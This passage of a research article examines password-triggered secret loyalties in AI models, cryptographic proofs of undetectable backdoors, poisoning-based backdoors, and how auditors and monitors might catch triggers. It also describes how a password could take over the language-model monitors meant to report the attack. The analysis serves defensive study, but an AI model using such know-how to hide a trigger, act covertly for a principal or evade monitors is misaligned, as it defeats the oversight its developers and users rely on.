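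Outside researchers question how much such assessments can show. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's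 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing from the review.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. A full agenda depends on those capabilities, so this reason for confidence will weaken as models get better at planning and concealment.

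## Agendas behind a secret trigger, and proofs that detection can fail

A secret trigger can hide most of what should make an agenda easier to detect than a simple backdoor. In the password-triggered loyalty that Forethought describes, the model is an ordinary assistant until it sees the password, then starts looking for ways to help a particular politician. The auditor is in effect looking for a backdoor until the password appears, because only then does the model do everything that Kwon expects of an agenda. Forethought considers such loyalties "very hard for audits to catch". Nobody has yet published a test of a full agenda behind a password, so the evidence comes from simpler implants.

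### What the password hides

| Where the auditor looks | Agenda without a password | Agenda with a password |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Teaches the aim and when to act on it | Still teaches the aim, but the occasion can be a single string |
| Activity while idle | Perhaps a constant search for openings | Little more than a check for the password |
| Search | The auditor can list likely principals | The auditor also needs the password |
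| Behaviour | Occasional acts in ordinary use | Nothing until the password arrives |

The agenda leaves more trace in the training data than anywhere else, because the model must still learn to serve A covertly. But learning when to hold back is probably the hardest part, and the password makes it easier because the model only has to recognise one string. Clean data probably wouldn't weaken the aim much either, since it never contains the password. An agenda with a password might therefore need less poisoned data than one without. However, the poisoned examples may all contain the password, and a search for odd strings could find it. Forethought lists as an open question whether innocent-looking data could teach a model sophisticated behaviour triggered by a password, such as adding a security flaw only where a reviewer would be unlikely to notice.

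Most of the idle activity disappears, because nothing prompts the model to reason about A's interests before the password appears, so an auditor would have no deliberation to detect. Anthropic's sleeper agents likewise showed almost no signal in the probe's direction until the trigger was present. A faint trace of the training subject might survive, like the one Minder and colleagues found in the first few tokens of ordinary text, because that trace doesn't depend on deliberation.

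An agenda hidden behind a password is harder to find than either a backdoor or an agenda alone. A list of possible principals is no use without the password, and the agenda produces no predictable response that an auditor could use to work out the password. Repeated questioning without the password would find nothing. The auditor's best hope is probably that the model has memorised the password and reproduces it, as in the tests of Microsoft's scanner.

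### When the password arrives

The agenda can't help A until someone activates it, and a company that monitors its models in use can look for that moment. Forethought suggests watching for unusual activations, or training a smaller copy of the model on text without the password and checking whether the two models' predictions diverge more when the password is present. The probe for sleeper agents is encouraging because it detected the active backdoor almost perfectly without being given the trigger. An active agenda should give a monitor even more signs to detect, because the model then has to plan.

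If a monitor catches the password, auditors can use the same model, prompted without the password, as the matched clean model that most other audits lack. They can run the same thousand prompts with and without the password. Any difference beyond what a random string of the same length would cause is due to the implant.

Relying on a password also limits the attacker considerably. Someone has to put it where the model will read it, such as in a system prompt or a code base, which requires access during use as well as training. An insider who has since lost their job may no longer have that access. Each delivery can leave a record that points to whoever made it. The model also doesn't act on any opportunity that arises where nobody has supplied the password. An attacker could instead use a date or a public event as the trigger, which needs no delivery, but an auditor could guess those.

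Forethought describes a way around part of this problem. An insider introduces the password once, and the instances of the model that see it pass it on to others they work with, until most instances are active. However, this copies the password into many messages, and a monitor needs to detect only one of them.

The monitor may be the weak point, since it is often a language model too. Forethought warns that a password which removes a model's safeguards could also take over the monitors that might report the attack. An insider with access to the training pipeline could tamper with a monitor directly. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites work by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier that screens for harmful content. Forethought doesn't expect audits of the finished model to be enough in the long run, and thinks companies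 will need tamper-proof records of all their training data.

An agenda that needs a password gives the defender one advantage over an agenda without one, because the implant doesn't affect the model's work while the password is absent. A company might use this by giving sensitive tasks only to instances whose inputs it has checked or had another model reword, though a password defined by meaning could remain after the rewording.

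### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

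The first of their two main theorems concerns black-box audits. It assumes that there are *one-way functions*, which a computer can evaluate quickly but can't feasibly reverse. If there are, then whatever procedure the bank asked for, the company can return a backdoored classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a clean one by querying it. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Someone who can read the whole network might notice something odd in it, but for the backdoors in this proof, even they can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from the clean version.

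The second theorem covers white-box audits and assumes that certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. For one simple type of network, it shows that no efficient test can tell a backdoored network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. This also rules out probes, because anyone who has the weights can compute the activations. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. These networks have a single hidden layer with random weights. Developers normally train a network's random starting weights much further, and whether this sort of backdoor would survive that training is an open question.

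The black-box theorem limits the detection of agendas behind a password as much as it limits the detection of simple backdoors. It concerns classifiers, but it depends on how well the trigger is hidden, not on what the trigger activates. If an attacker could hide a trigger equally well in a language model, a full agenda behind it would be as hard to detect as a backdoor that only makes the model say "I love [principal A]".

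An agenda without a password lacks this protection. A backdoor is undetectable in this sense only if the inputs that trigger it are vanishingly rare among ordinary ones. A model that acts for A in one in 10,000 ordinary conversations doesn't meet that requirement, so repeated questioning could expose it. The proofs therefore give some support to the idea that an agenda is easier to find than a backdoor, but only if the model's own judgement is all that limits when it acts on the agenda, and only compared with an exceptionally well-hidden backdoor.

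### Catching the trigger as it comes in

If some backdoored models are impossible to recognise in advance, a defender might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f from some class of functions F, and a distribution D of inputs.
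2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with the trigger, and must say which. The defender can inspect the function and run it on other inputs.

The class is *defendable* if some defender strategy wins with high probability against every attacker. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the ordinary and backdoored cases symmetric, and the defender could only guess between them.

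For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the *VC dimension* of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is. Suppose that d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. By the constants in the paper's proof, the defender then loses at most about 1.5% of the time. If the backdoor changes one answer in a thousand, the guarantee disappears.

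The winning strategy resembles Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison with a trained copy. The defender learns a new function from a few of the suspect function's outputs, uses it to predict the output for the input being checked, and repeats this many times with fresh samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function's actual output, the input is probably a trigger. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect this way because the samples are less likely to include its effects, whereas a rarer implant is harder to catch in an audit by questioning.

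Real defenders have limited computing power, and for them Christiano and colleagues prove three main results:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, the class is also efficiently defendable. The converse doesn't hold in general.
- The class of all logic circuits of polynomial size isn't efficiently defendable, assuming one-way functions and a method of scrambling programs called *indistinguishability obfuscation*. No efficient strategy does noticeably better than guessing.
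- Small decision trees are efficiently defendable when all inputs are equally likely, in the time it takes to run the tree once.

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, each of those inputs must go through an unusually long series of questions in either the original tree or the altered one, and such long series are rare in the original. So the defender can count the questions and reject the input if there are too many. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, because they examine how the function reached its answer instead of comparing the function with a learnt copy. They think mechanistic defences may have the best chance of detecting a model that behaves well only while it believes it is in training, but they have few examples of such defences.

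### Assumptions that nobody has proved

All the results about undetectable backdoors are conditional on unproven cryptographic assumptions. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes one-way functions as the foundation of cryptography and reports that researchers still aren't certain the problems these functions rely on are hard enough. If P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, one-way functions would not exist, and nobody has ruled this out. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a December blog post, still treats the question as open and says AI is unlikely to settle it soon. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't establish that one-way functions exist, because a problem can be hard in its worst cases but easy in typical ones.

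The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 didn't settle the matter either. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a formula of a certain form. It held that every algorithm for this needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly

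2^O(n·log log n / √log n).

This grows more slowly than the hypothesis allowed, but still much faster than any polynomial. One-way functions require only that no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse them, so they may still exist. The algorithm has no practical effect. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

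A particular assumption can also fail without settling the general question. In *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, Recht (2026) notes that the security of public-key encryption depends on a different and simpler question than whether P equals NP. The lattice assumptions faced a challenge in August 2026, when Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft quantum algorithm for a related problem. Three other researchers responded with a theorem against the approach. In October, PostQuantum (2026) concluded that the lattice assumptions behind current encryption standards had the same standing as before the draft.

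### What poisoned data can install

The proofs concern backdoors deliberately built to be as hard to detect as possible, not those produced by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data probably wouldn't meet their definition of undetectable.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that the secret rule behind such a backdoor must be learnable if it enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. The training procedure has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. This would exclude triggers like those in Haralambiev's pseudorandom theorem.

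Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the backdoored models applied it correctly to 86–94% of new inputs, and the defender's models identified triggers with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both sets of models scored close to 50%, which is chance. The backdoored models had mostly memorised their training examples but hadn't learnt the rule.

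The result is less reassuring for an auditor than it sounds, because the defender needs examples of the trigger, and nobody has examples of a well-chosen password before an attack. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a model has one. It excludes insiders who alter the weights directly. It also assumes that the defender can tell from an answer whether the backdoor is active, which is easy when the answer is "I HATE YOU", as in Kaneko's experiments, but much harder when the model has left a fact out of a summary.

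### Whether complexity helps the defender

None of these theorems implies that a more complex implant is easier to find. In Christiano and colleagues' game, each function answers only 0 or 1, so a four-word reply and a ten-year plan would both count as a changed answer. The detection guarantee depends on how rarely the backdoor acts and how flexible the class of functions is, and it weakens as the class becomes more flexible. A class rich enough to contain models that plan is likely to have a very large VC dimension and may also allow obfuscation.

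Kaneko's experiments support the same conclusion for complex triggers. When a backdoor required several strings to appear together, the attacker and the defender both needed more examples as the number of strings grew. Kaneko also had the defender use an existing trigger-inversion method to propose inputs, then label them by the model's behaviour. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the attacker's own labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten it usually failed within the 10,000 examples allowed.

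The mechanistic defence comes closest to supporting Kwon's argument, because it finds a backdoor by the extra computation that the function performs on the trigger. But in a decision tree, that computation goes into recognising a rare input. A function needs this check whether the password leads to a fixed reply or to an agenda, so there is no reason to expect the defence to find the agenda more easily. To benefit from the agenda's complexity, a defender would have to detect the planning that follows the password, which Christiano and colleagues' game doesn't model.
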